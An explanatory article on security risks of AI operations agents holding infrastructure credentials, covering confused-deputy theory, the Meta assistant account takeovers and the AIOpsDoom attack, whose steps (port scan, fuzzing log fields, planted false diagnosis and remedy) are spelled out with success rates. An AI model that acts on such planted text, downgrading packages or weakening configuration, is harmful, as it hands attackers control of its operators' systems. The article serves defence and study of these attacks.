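# Security risks of AI agents with privileged access to infrastructure: confused deputies, credential abuse and controls

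## Operations agents and the access they hold

Every company that runs software on servers needs people to answer alerts, work out why a service has slowed down or stopped, and then restart it, give it more memory or undo the last release. This work is called IT operations. An *operations agent* is an AI system, built around a language model, that does part of this work by using tools to investigate or change running infrastructure. Researchers class these systems as AIOps (AI for IT operations), a term that also covers older machine-learning products for detecting anomalies.

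The two largest cloud vendors both sell an operations agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) made AWS DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026, for systems in its own cloud, in Microsoft's Azure cloud and in customers' own data centres. Microsoft sells Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent. In its product announcement, Microsoft reports that it runs more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents.

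An operations agent has four parts: a language model, tools, a loop and a credential. The model takes in text and produces text. The tools are programs that the model can call by name. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* lists separate tools for reading the state of Azure and for changing it, along with tools that run terminal commands, Python scripts and database queries. The loop is ordinary software that passes the result of each call to the model and prompts it for the next step, until the model produces a diagnosis or a fix. The credential makes other systems accept the calls, so a misled agent can take a database offline rather than only give bad advice.

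### An online shop and its agent

An imaginary online shop has a public website, a checkout service and a database. Customers report problems through a support form, and each report opens a ticket. The shop publishes its website's code, so anyone can propose a change. Its operations agent reads logs and tickets and looks up recent code changes when something breaks. The agent may restart services, change the version of a software package that a service uses, and edit configuration. It holds one credential for all of this, and nobody approves its changes individually.

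A *credential* is a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of who is calling. When the shop's agent sends a server a request to restart the checkout service, the server checks the agent's credential and restarts the service, but it cannot check why the agent sent the request.

A credential's permissions depend on the *role* attached to it, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to act in a cloud account. The shop might define a role called "shop-repair" that permits reading logs, restarting services and editing configuration, but gives no access to the payroll system. Azure SRE Agent acts through a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for a program rather than a person, and administrators attach roles to it. With the Reader role, the agent can only view resources. With the Contributor role on a resource group, a set of related cloud resources,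 it can manage everything in that group, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*.

*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Microsoft advises customers to start with write access to a single resource, use a resource group for production, and limit access to a whole subscription (the account that contains the groups) to development and testing. AWS advises customers to give its agent's roles only the read permissions an investigation needs.

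Agents also reach systems outside the cloud account, often through an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools and data to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for describing and calling tools. The shop could use one to let its agent query records in the monitoring service Datadog without writing any code for the connection. Each such connection tends to add another credential. AWS's *What's new*, a list of changes to the product, records that since 31 August 2026 customers can register an MCP server that needs up to three secrets. Its example is Datadog, which needs two. AWS warns that tools a customer adds may lack the security controls of AWS's own tools, and that planted instructions could put the added tools to unintended uses.

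### One incident, from alert to fix

Products differ in detail, but *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, reduces the agents' work to a common cycle of activation, analysis and submitting a solution. The researchers describe their paper as the first security analysis of such agents.

**Activation.** An alert usually starts the agent. Monitoring software raises an alert when a rule matches, for instance when a website returns an unusual number of "page not found" errors within a few minutes. A ticket or a message in a chat channel can also start the agent. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, AWS's agent starts from a ticketing system, from a webhook (an automatic message that one program sends another when something happens) or by hand. Customers can also build their own agents that run on a schedule. In the shop, failed checkouts pass a threshold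 at three in the morning, and the alert starts the agent instead of waking an engineer. Anyone who can cause enough errors or file a ticket can therefore choose when the agent starts.

**Analysis.** The agent now gathers *telemetry*, the logs, metrics and traces that record what a system is doing. A log is a series of text entries about single events, such as the checkout service rejecting an order at 03:02 because the database did not answer. A metric is a number measured over time, such as the share of memory in use each minute. A trace follows one request through the system and shows how long each component took to handle it. The agent queries these records, reads the results, and queries again over several rounds. AWS's agent also checks code changes and deployment history, because a release shortly before the trouble began is a likely cause.

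In an illustrative example from Microsoft, an alert is triggered at 3:47 by high memory use on a production service. The agent acknowledges the alert and finds that memory use has climbed to 94 per cent over two hours, with no recent deployment. It retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar problem in January, and recommends a restart. After the restart, memory use is at 42 per cent, and the agent closes the incident.

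Most of what the agent read there was numbers from the company's own machines. Logs can also contain text chosen by outsiders, because the entry for a failed request often copies part of the request to help an engineer see what went wrong. A *tainted field* is a part of a record whose content an outsider can choose. In the shop, these include the words typed into the search box, the product number in a web address and the name that a visitor's browser reports.

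**Remediation.** Pasquini and colleagues distinguish human-in-the-loop operation, where a person carries out the fix the agent recommends, from fully autonomous operation, where the agent handles the whole task. Commercial products add an intermediate option, in which the agent proposes a fix and carries it out after a person approves it. Some companies prefer that the agent only open a work item or notify a team, and leave the repair to their usual procedures. The shop's agent, which needs no approval, concludes that a recent version of a database package is at fault, installs the previous version, restarts the checkout service and checks that orders go through again.

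An operations agent that can change package versions in production may save an engineer an hour's sleep when it diagnoses a fault correctly. If the diagnosis is wrong, the same permissions would let it deploy a worse version just as fast.

### What deployed products may change

Read access lets an agent see the state of a system, while write access lets it deploy, configure or delete. The documentation for both products separates the two types of access, but the products differ on when a person must approve a change.

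Azure SRE Agent starts with the Reader role and cannot change anything until an administrator grants it more permissions. Microsoft says it can then run any operation available through Azure's command-line program that its identity permits, such as restarting an application, resizing a virtual machine or assigning a role to someone. Whatever the agent's permissions, Microsoft blocks it from running delete or remove commands and from accessing Key Vault, the Azure service that stores passwords and keys. The agent also cannot modify a resource on which an administrator has set a read-only lock. These exclusions are sensible, but a bad configuration change can still cause an outage without deleting anything.

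In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents and advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on any pattern. As of June 2026, however, new response plans and scheduled tasks started in Autonomous mode. The agent-wide setting was Review, but it applied only to plans and tasks that had no mode of their own. A customer who grants a write role and keeps the plan's default mode therefore has an agent that changes production without approval.

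In Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails, posts to Microsoft Teams and queries outside data sources without approval, unless the customer sets up further controls.

If the agent lacks a permission, it can request it temporarily. According to Microsoft, an administrator authorises the action with their own credentials, and the agent returns to its own identity when the operation ends. This is a form of *delegated access*, in which the agent acts with a user's permissions instead of its own.

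For most of its short life, AWS DevOps Agent had tools that could not change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. In June 2026, AWS's security guide listed this restriction first among its safeguards against planted instructions. On 25 August 2026, AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but actions that create or modify resources are off until the customer enables them, so the old safeguard now holds only for customers who have not done so.

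Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested this AWS feature within days of its release, on a demonstration system with deliberate faults. The agent diagnosed a missing network route, asked for approval, and added the route once Takayama approved, after which the application recovered. An earlier attempt to restore a deleted firewall rule failed because AWS did not list that operation as a supported change. Every change to an AWS account needs such an approval, and AWS narrows the agent's permissions for each change. In principle, then, Azure's agent can repair production overnight with no one on hand, while AWS's agent needs someone to approve the repair.

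Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, an article about a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, calls read-only assistance useful and low-risk. It considers bounded execution behind strong checks defensible, and is sceptical of claims about open-ended self-repair across large production systems. That ranking seems right, but the risk of read-only access depends on what the agent can read and where it can send it. AWS, for example, does not filter personal information out of its agent's summaries, and tells customers to remove it from their logs beforehand. If a shop's logs contain home addresses and the agent posts a summary to a chat channel that half the company can see, it can disclose those addresses without using any write access.

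### Where an attacker starts

An attacker can obtain the agent's credential, for instance by finding a key in a leaked file, and then call the shop's systems directly. An attacker can also influence what the agent does with the credential without taking it. The basic technique is *indirect prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and adds a line telling any software that handles the ticket to mark it as top priority. If the agent obeys, it is following a stranger's instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a place to write something the agent will later read. Which places are available depends on the attacker's position.

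**An anonymous visitor** has the least access. Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker without privileged access who can use the target's public website or programming interface. This attacker does not know which model or agent product the company uses, or whether a person approves the agent's fixes. The attack requires only that the company uses an operations agent, has a public interface, and records some of the input from that interface in its telemetry. The researchers consider these conditions generally true of any system with such an agent. A visitor to the shop can influence the tainted fields, and the researchers used fields like these to steer agents towards harmful repairs. AWS makes customers responsible for connecting only trusted data sources. A shop open to the public cannot fully meet that condition, because its logs exist partly to record what strangers send.

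**A customer who can file tickets** can write whole paragraphs of ordinary prose, rather than just the short search terms that appear in a log, and the shop expects to read them. Where tickets start investigations, the customer's text is also the first thing the agent sees. The disadvantage for the attacker is that a ticket usually has an account or an email address attached.

**A contributor to a repository** can write code, comments and descriptions of proposed changes (pull requests), all of which agents read. AWS's agent has been able to review pull requests automatically since June 2026. AWS ranks injected instructions as the most severe risk in software development with AI agents, and names issue descriptions among the untrusted content that agents read. The risk depends largely on whether the contributor can accept changes or only propose them. Since August 2026, AWS customers have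 been able to import a custom agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that govern all its work, from a text file in a GitHub repository. Someone with the right to change that file doesn't need to trick the model into following injected instructions, because their text becomes the agent's instructions the next time a colleague synchronises the file.

**An employee with few permissions** may be able to read the agent's reports, knows which systems it watches, and can often write to places that outsiders never reach, such as internal runbooks (written procedures for handling known faults) or the tags that label cloud resources. AWS lists these authorised users as a separate risk because they may be able to alter the data the agent consumes. According to Microsoft's *User roles*, the lowest role in Azure SRE Agent can view conversations and incidents but cannot chat with the agent or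 request an action, and only administrators can approve changes in Review mode. Those rules govern requests the employee makes to the agent under their own name. But if the employee leaves a sentence in a resource tag, it reaches the model as data about the system, and the agent reads it while holding permissions the employee does not have.

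## The confused deputy problem

An agent that obeys an instruction an employee wrote in a resource tag is a *confused deputy*. Security engineers use this term for a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who doesn't. The problem is about fifty years old. In the original case, the program was a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form a machine can run.

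### A compiler and a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran the compiler on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language its customers used, so its engineers had the compiler record statistics in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing file.

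A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output, and Tymshare lost them.

Neither the customer nor the compiler exceeded its permissions. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. But the rule did not require checking the customer's permissions, which did not cover the billing file.

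Hardy finds a fault in each of the obvious fixes. Limiting the compiler to the customer's directory would block output that customers had good reasons to send elsewhere. Barring debugging output from SYSX would block people who had legitimate access to that directory. The compiler could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

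Tymshare's code for writing the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its new permission. The same can happen to an operations agent. A connection to the ticket system is fairly harmless while the agent can only read, but it becomes dangerous when an administrator gives the agent a write role, even though the connection itself has not changed.

### Authority that comes with the request

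The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and it could not specify to the operating system which one to use for a particular file. Later writers call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program can use on any request without specifying on whose behalf it acts.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler chose the customer's authority for debugging output, the operating system would refuse to open the billing file. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" in Hardy's last written version.

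His preferred remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no access to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file and uses it only when writing statistics. Similarly, hotel guests who must give the porter their own room key can't send him into someone else's room, as they could if he carried a master key and went to whatever room number they called out.

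The online shop's agent uses a single credential with broad access for every call it makes, whether the call was prompted by an engineer's question, an alert or a line in a log. With capabilities, an engineer who wanted the checkout service restarted would give the agent the authority to restart that service, and the agent could not use that authority to edit the website's configuration.

### A definition for agents

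Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem in terms of permissions. They collect all the permissions in a system into a set of pairs, R. If the pair (a, b) is in R, then a has permission to access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user here is the authenticated person who started the task, ∉ means "is not in", and ∈ means "is in". In their example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access for its administrative duties, and it runs the query with its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

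The definition fits the shop well if we add a customer service clerk who can chat with the agent but cannot edit configuration settings. The clerk asks the agent to raise the refund limit, which is one of those settings, to placate an angry customer. The agent has permission to change the limit, so it is a confused deputy if it complies, even when the clerk has no malicious intent and writes nothing deceptive.

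Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of source authorization, their requirement that an agent carry out instructions only from authorised sources. However, their combined formula for a secure action treats this requirement as met if the source has logged in or the action serves the task. The clerk has logged in, so the request passes. A separate condition in the formula can catch the request, because the source of a tool call's arguments must have permission to reach the call's destination. Software that implements such a check must therefore confirm who the clerk is and also look up whether the clerk could have made the change directly.

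### When the instruction comes from a stranger

Suppose an engineer with full rights over the checkout service asks the agent why orders are failing. The agent reads a log containing text that a visitor typed into the search box, and that text leads it to install a vulnerable version of the database package. The visitor has no right to change packages, so the agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. But the formal definition compares the agent's permissions with the engineer's, and the engineer does have the right to change packages. If an alert had started the agent instead, there would be no user to compare it with.

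Delegated access would stop the clerk from raising the refund limit, because the agent would have only the clerk's permissions. It would not stop the visitor, because the agent would have the engineer's permissions, which cover the package change.

Siu and colleagues treat planted text separately, as indirect prompt injection. They say this occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A cooking agent that follows a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F is using an unauthenticated source, but baking serves the task, so this is not an attack. A summarising agent that follows an emailed instruction to send customer data to an outside address meets both conditions.

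The confused deputy definition can cover planted text if we replace the user with the source of the instruction:

(source of the instruction, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

The visitor then takes the engineer's place, and the case fits the definition. Applying this version requires working out which text in the model's context caused the action. Siu and colleagues use an "instruction attribution function" for this, but describe it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. The extended definition is also too broad, because the recipe's author has no permission to use the reader's oven either, so it needs the same exemption for actions that serve the task.

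That exemption is awkward for an operations agent, since an attacker can plant an instruction that looks like part of the requested repair. Siu and colleagues give an example with a similar difficulty, in which a user tells an agent to order ingredients and text on a recipe website specifies the payment method. They call this a violation, but paying serves the task, and the source condition in their combined formula exempts any action that does so. The package version in the shop is like the payment method, because the engineer did want the checkout service repaired and the stranger supplied only a detail of the repair.

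### What changes when the deputy is a language model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists three differences between an agent and a classical program such as the compiler.

An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text in its prompt, so it may ignore a planted instruction in one test and follow it, or a slightly different wording of it, in the next. The compiler, by contrast, would have overwritten the billing file every time, so an engineer could have reproduced the fault with a single test.

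An agent's authority is also spread over many parties: the user, the company that operates the agent, the software that runs it, any sub-agents that handle parts of the task, and the services they call. At Tymshare, one operating system tracked both who had run the compiler and what licence the compiler had. In an agent system, there may be no single component that has all the equivalent information.

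Finally, the customer at Tymshare made an explicit request to the compiler, with a file name where a file name belonged, whereas the attacker's request to an agent arrives as content inside a document, an email or a tool's response. The visitor to the shop, for example, puts an instruction where a description of what went wrong belongs.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the differences with a constructed example about invoices:

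1. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent opens a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text requests a further action, such as a payment.
4. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent, but does not pass on the restriction that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can confirm which program called it, but it cannot determine that an email prompted the call.

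The fourth step has no counterpart in the Tymshare case. The user's restriction existed only as an understanding about the task, and it was lost when the work passed to the sub-agent. A sub-agent with a read-only credential could not have paid anyone, whatever the email contained.

### Prompt injection under an older name?

The term "confused deputy" dates from 1988, but confused deputy attacks that use planted text work by ordinary prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority.

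But prompt injection and the confused deputy problem can each occur without the other. The clerk who asks for a higher refund limit has not injected anything. A model immune to planted instructions would probably still raise the limit, because the clerk is a legitimate user with a clear request. Conversely, text planted on a web page can make a chatbot with no tools or credentials recommend a bad product. This is prompt injection, but the chatbot has no authority for anyone to misuse.

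The older name also suggests different fixes. If the problem is seen as models obeying planted text, the natural fix is a better model or a filter that recognises such text. Seeing it as misplaced authority leads instead to narrowing the credential or adding a policy check, a rule that ordinary software evaluates outside the model before it allows a tool call. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often, but want external checks to make the final decision because training gives only probabilistic protection. This seems right for an agent that can change production systems, since the shop can limit what the agent's credential permits even though it cannot control what strangers type into its search box.

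A better objection is that Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to language models. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote the customer's output, so they could use the right capability in each place. A language model chooses its calls as it runs, so programmers have no such lines in which to specify the capability.

Surapani and colleagues argue that the confused deputy problem cannot arise under a strict capability design, because untrusted content cannot make the agent use unrelated authority. This conclusion is too strong for operations work, where the authority an attacker wants is often closely related to the task. If an engineer gives the agent a capability to change the checkout service's packages, the agent can still install the version that a visitor suggested. The capability is still worthwhile because it would protect the rest of the shop.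 None of the agent frameworks in their review enforces this design all the way from the user to the final service.

### Meta's account-recovery assistant

In early June 2026, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported hackers' claims that they had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address associated with each account. Intruders had taken over the Obama White House account and the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account at around the same time. Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, so it had authority over accounts that the people asking did not own.

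Meta disputes that the assistant was at fault. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains that locked-out users could ask for a password reset link by email. Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path stopped the system from properly checking that the email address belonged to the account. The system therefore sent strangers reset links for other people's accounts.

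The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 affected people and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. The true number may be lower because, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the legitimate owners may have accessed some of the accounts Meta counted.

Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, protected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) repeated researchers' claims that it did not. But Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) reported that the hackers said their method failed against accounts that used it, and Meta said the same in its letter. This control,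 which did not depend on the assistant, therefore seems to have worked.

Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that hackers tricked the chatbot, and also quotes Meta's explanation. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the hackers' videos show that a plain request worked and Meta's letter offers a reason why. Meta has an interest in describing the fault as an ordinary bug, but it knows its own code, and the hackers did not need to know why their request succeeded.

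Whichever explanation is correct, Meta's system was a confused deputy, because it used its authority over an account for someone who had none. The hackers could ask the assistant directly, so they did not need to plant text for it to find later. The case resembles the clerk's request, except that a locked-out user has not logged in, so Siu and colleagues' definition does not strictly cover it. If Meta's explanation is correct, the missing safeguard was a comparison between two email addresses, which ordinary software can do more reliably than a language model. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and promises to fix the check before relaunch.

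### The cloud remedy and its limits

Cloud providers already have a remedy for confused deputies among their own services. Suppose the shop's provider runs a logging service that saves customers' logs to their storage, and the shop gives the service permission to write to the shop's storage. Another customer then sets up logging and names the shop's storage as the destination. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the logging service has permission to write there, so it puts the other customer's logs in the shop's storage.

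The remedy is to make the service identify the account and resource it is acting for. On AWS, the shop can set its storage to accept the logging service's requests only if they include the shop's account number and the identifier of its log source. The logging service takes these values from its own information about the job, so the other customer cannot simply type in the shop's. AWS offers a related safeguard for outside companies, such as monitoring firms, that take on roles in many customers' accounts. The firm gives each customer a different identifier and presents it when acting for that customer, and AWS refuses the role if the identifier does not match.

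These measures work when a service might act for the wrong customer, but they do not help when a visitor's text leads the shop's agent to install a bad package, because everything in the agent's request is true. The request comes from the shop's agent, in the shop's account, and concerns the shop's checkout service. The visitor influenced the agent earlier, when the model read the log, and no field in the request records this.

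Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap in the permission systems that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents. These systems can confirm an agent's identity and restrict the types of tools or services it can use. They do not record which task justifies a call or what the person behind the task authorised, or account for what the agent read beforehand. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and to send email can therefore do one after the other.

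## Misleading an agent through telemetry

An anonymous visitor can put text into some fields of the shop's logs, and the agent that reads those logs may treat that text as evidence of what went wrong.

Pasquini and colleagues automated this attack in a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. In about nine out of ten trials, the attack led an operations agent to propose the harmful repair the researchers had chosen. They also built a defence that stopped the attack every time, but it relies on assumptions about telemetry that do not hold at every company.

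### Why logs contain outsiders' words

Error logs include outsiders' input because it helps engineers find faults. The address of a missing page may reveal a typo in one of the shop's own links, the name of the visitor's browser can show that a fault affects only that browser, and the username in a failed login shows which account someone may be trying to break into. In CyberWire's interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini explains that the attack uses errors because they are what a company most wants to log.

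Cloud providers' logs have the same property. Whoever uploads or requests a file in cloud storage chooses the name in the request, and the provider's log repeats it word for word. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) considers this the right way to keep a log, but concludes that any language model reading the log is reading untrusted input. Omitting the names would be a poor solution because an investigator needs to know exactly what someone asked for.

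*Log injection* is older than language models. In the traditional attack, the attacker enters characters that make one log entry look like two, or that cut an entry short, usually to hide a break-in. Companies can prevent this by enforcing a strict log format, but that doesn't stop text planted to mislead an agent, because the text fits the format. For example, the username field might contain a sentence about database versions. The attacker also needs very little access. *LogJack* (2026) studies a similar attack through cloud logs that requires no cloud permissions, only some influence over the error messages that an application writes.

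### One field, from request to context

SocialNet, one of the applications in the experiments, is a social network whose users can follow each other. One of the planted texts reached the agent like this:

1. The attacker asks to follow a user, but enters a sentence in place of the user's name.
2. The application finds no user with that name and returns an error.
3. The web server writes a log entry with the time, the sender's network address and the whole sentence, which it describes as a user who is not registered.
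4. Many similar errors arrive within a minute and trigger an alert, which starts the agent.
5. The agent checks metrics for network errors, dropped packets and memory use, and then requests the web server's log.
6. The log tool returns the entry, and the agent's software adds it to the model's context.

The log entry is accurate, but it shows only that somebody sent that sentence as a username. The agent instead used it as evidence of what was wrong with the server.

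In a longer version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues reproduce one agent's written reasoning during such an attack. Before reading the log, the agent noted that the metrics showed no clear cause. Afterwards, it wrote that the logs gave the cause and a suggested fix, then submitted its answer without making another query to check the claim.

### Reconnaissance, errors and an alert

An attacker using the researchers' tool, AIOpsDoom, first scans the target's open network ports, which often reveals the server software and its version. A crawler then records a browsing session on the website and lists every place that accepts input, such as a login form, search box or shopping basket.

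Next, a *fuzzer*, a program that sends deliberately malformed requests, puts the planted text into each of these fields, one at a time, because the attacker doesn't know which ones the application logs. They include fields that people rarely see, such as the browser name and the address of the page the visitor came from. The fuzzer also requests pages that don't exist, which reliably causes an error on most websites. It sends the requests in random order so that every kind has a chance to appear in the most recent telemetry, which is often all that agents read.

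For every 100 requests, the fuzzer produced about 75 tainted telemetry entries on SocialNet, 22 on HotelReservation, a hotel booking application, and only five or six on AstronomyShop, an online shop. The attack still succeeded in 92 per cent of trials on AstronomyShop. A low rate of tainted entries therefore offers little protection, because the agent may need to read only one of them.

The same requests can also trigger the agent. In the main experiments, an alert went off when an application returned more than 100 "page not found" or "server error" responses within 60 seconds, and the fuzzer caused enough errors to exceed this limit. The applications had no other fault, so the agent was investigating an incident that the attack had created. A correct diagnosis would have been that someone was sending bad requests.

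Companies can't avoid the problem by choosing a different trigger. The researchers also ran the combination of agent and model that had best resisted the attack in the main experiments on a schedule, with no alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. The longer version of Pasquini and colleagues' paper reports that the attack succeeded in all ten trials on SocialNet when the alert was for failed logins instead of missing pages.

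If the company applies the agent's repair, the attacker can exploit the weakness it introduces, such as a known security hole in an old software version. The agent chooses the repair itself, based on false evidence, without a direct order from the attacker.

### A false cause with a plausible remedy

The researchers call their planted text *adversarial reward-hacking*. Ordinary reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Pasquini's example in the CyberWire interview is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each bit of dust it collects, so it drops the dust and collects it again. The robot's designers left that shortcut open by accident, whereas an attacker deliberately creates one by giving the agent a ready-made answer to the question it is investigating.

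The text has two parts. The *lead* gives a false cause for the errors, which must fit the alert the attacker plans to trigger. The *body* recommends a remedy that would make sense if the false cause were true. The attacker can make both more convincing by including facts from the port scan, such as the name of the web server software. A short label that presents the text as a solution or a hint also helps, partly because it sets the text apart from the rest of the log entry. GPT-4.1 could write the texts from the scan results, the expected alert and the harmful remedy, so the researchers didn't have to write each one by hand.

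For the imaginary shop, the lead might attribute failed checkouts to a conflict between the web server and a recent database package, and the body might recommend an earlier version of the package. Engineers routinely undo recent upgrades, so the recommendation looks normal unless someone checks that version for security holes.

A false diagnosis planted in telemetry may be harder for an agent to resist than the more familiar kind of prompt injection, which tells the model to ignore its instructions and do something else. Such an order conflicts with the agent's task, and developers have trained models to resist it. A false diagnosis fits the task, because the agent is supposed to find a cause and a remedy, so the agent might well act on it.

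Pasquini and colleagues tested this difference by replacing their text with ten common injection phrases, each followed by a harmful remedy. They used SocialNet with the agent and model that had been easiest to attack. None of the phrases worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6 per cent of runs, ignored it in 42.9 per cent, and ran out of time in the rest. With the same application, agent and model, the false diagnoses had succeeded in all 15 trials. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison covers only one configuration and about 30 runs, so it doesn't show that ordinary phrases never work.

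*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found a similar pattern in security logs. The experiment added text to the log fields that an attacker controls, then had a small model, GPT-4o mini, label the entries as harmless or malicious. Direct orders to ignore instructions never made the model label a malicious entry as harmless, but text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator did so for 68 per cent of malicious entries when the model had no special protection. The model had no tools, so the result concerns only its judgement, but it suggests that a company that tests its agent only with direct orders will overestimate the agent's safety. The detection products that Pasquini and colleagues tried also missed most planted text. Two of the three caught none, and the third caught 15 per cent.

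### What happened in 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues ran their experiments in AIOpsLab, a benchmark for measuring how well agents handle faults in realistic applications, but let an attacker write some of the evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that benchmarks with only clean, authoritative incident descriptions probably overstate how much autonomy is safe.

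They tested two agents on all three applications. One followed a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The other, Flash, also supervises its own workflow and can learn from past failures. Each agent ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three harmful remedies:

- adding a malicious source of software packages, which would let the attacker run any code on the system
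- downgrading a service to a version with known security holes
- weakening the configuration, for instance by switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one.

These choices give 36 combinations. The researchers ran each five times on freshly installed machines, for a total of 180 trials. An agent had 35 rounds to submit a diagnosis and a remedy, and the attack failed if the agent submitted nothing.

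"Success" means that the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's. It doesn't mean that anyone carried out the remedy or broke into a system. Another language model, o4-mini, decided whether the remedies matched. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes, but an error rate of 10 per cent could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample. However, deciding whether two remedies are the same is fairly easy.

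The table adds up the individual results that Pasquini and colleagues list in the longer version.

| Application | Successful attacks on GPT-4o | Successful attacks on GPT-4.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| AstronomyShop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 55 of 60 |
| HotelReservation | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 49 of 60 |
| All applications | 86 of 90 | 76 of 90 | 162 of 180 |

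This is a success rate of 90 per cent, which both versions of the paper report. However, the conference version also lists 20 failed runs, which would mean 160 successes, or 88.9 per cent. The difference comes from HotelReservation, which has 11 failures in one version and 13 in the other. Koetzle and Pasquini's *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* gives a third figure, 89.2 per cent. The researchers should reconcile these numbers, but none of them would change the conclusion.

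Downgrading a service was the most successful remedy, at 93 per cent, against 88 per cent for each of the others. The researchers think this is because it looks most like an ordinary repair. Defenders can't forbid an operations agent from undoing upgrades without losing much of its value.

The most resistant combination was Flash with GPT-4.1, which still proposed the attacker's remedy in 37 of 45 trials (82.2 per cent). The researchers conclude that more advanced models are safer because they more often notice that the tainted entries make no sense. The table only partly supports this. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage comes from HotelReservation, where an outsider's words reached the telemetry only as part of a web address. Software replaces spaces and some punctuation in web addresses with codes, so the planted sentence arrived garbled, and GPT-4.1 dismissed it more often than GPT-4o did. On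 the other two applications, where the text was easy to read, Flash with GPT-4.1 resisted in only two of 30 trials.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an 82 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.82)² = 1 − 0.0324 ≈ 97%.

Real attempts on one company are unlikely to be fully independent, because whatever spoiled the attacker's text the first time may spoil it again. On HotelReservation, the attack on the strongest combination succeeded in nine of 15 trials. At that rate, two independent attempts would have an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The agent also recognised the attack in some of the failed trials, and a warning might lead engineers to block the attacker before the second attempt. Still, a defence that stops one attempt in five gives little protection against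 an attacker who can keep sending requests.

The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from August 2024 and April 2025. Newer models may resist the attack more often, so the 82 per cent success rate may not apply to an agent installed today. Whichever model is used, though, a failed request can still reach its context until someone changes what the agent reads.

### True details in a false diagnosis

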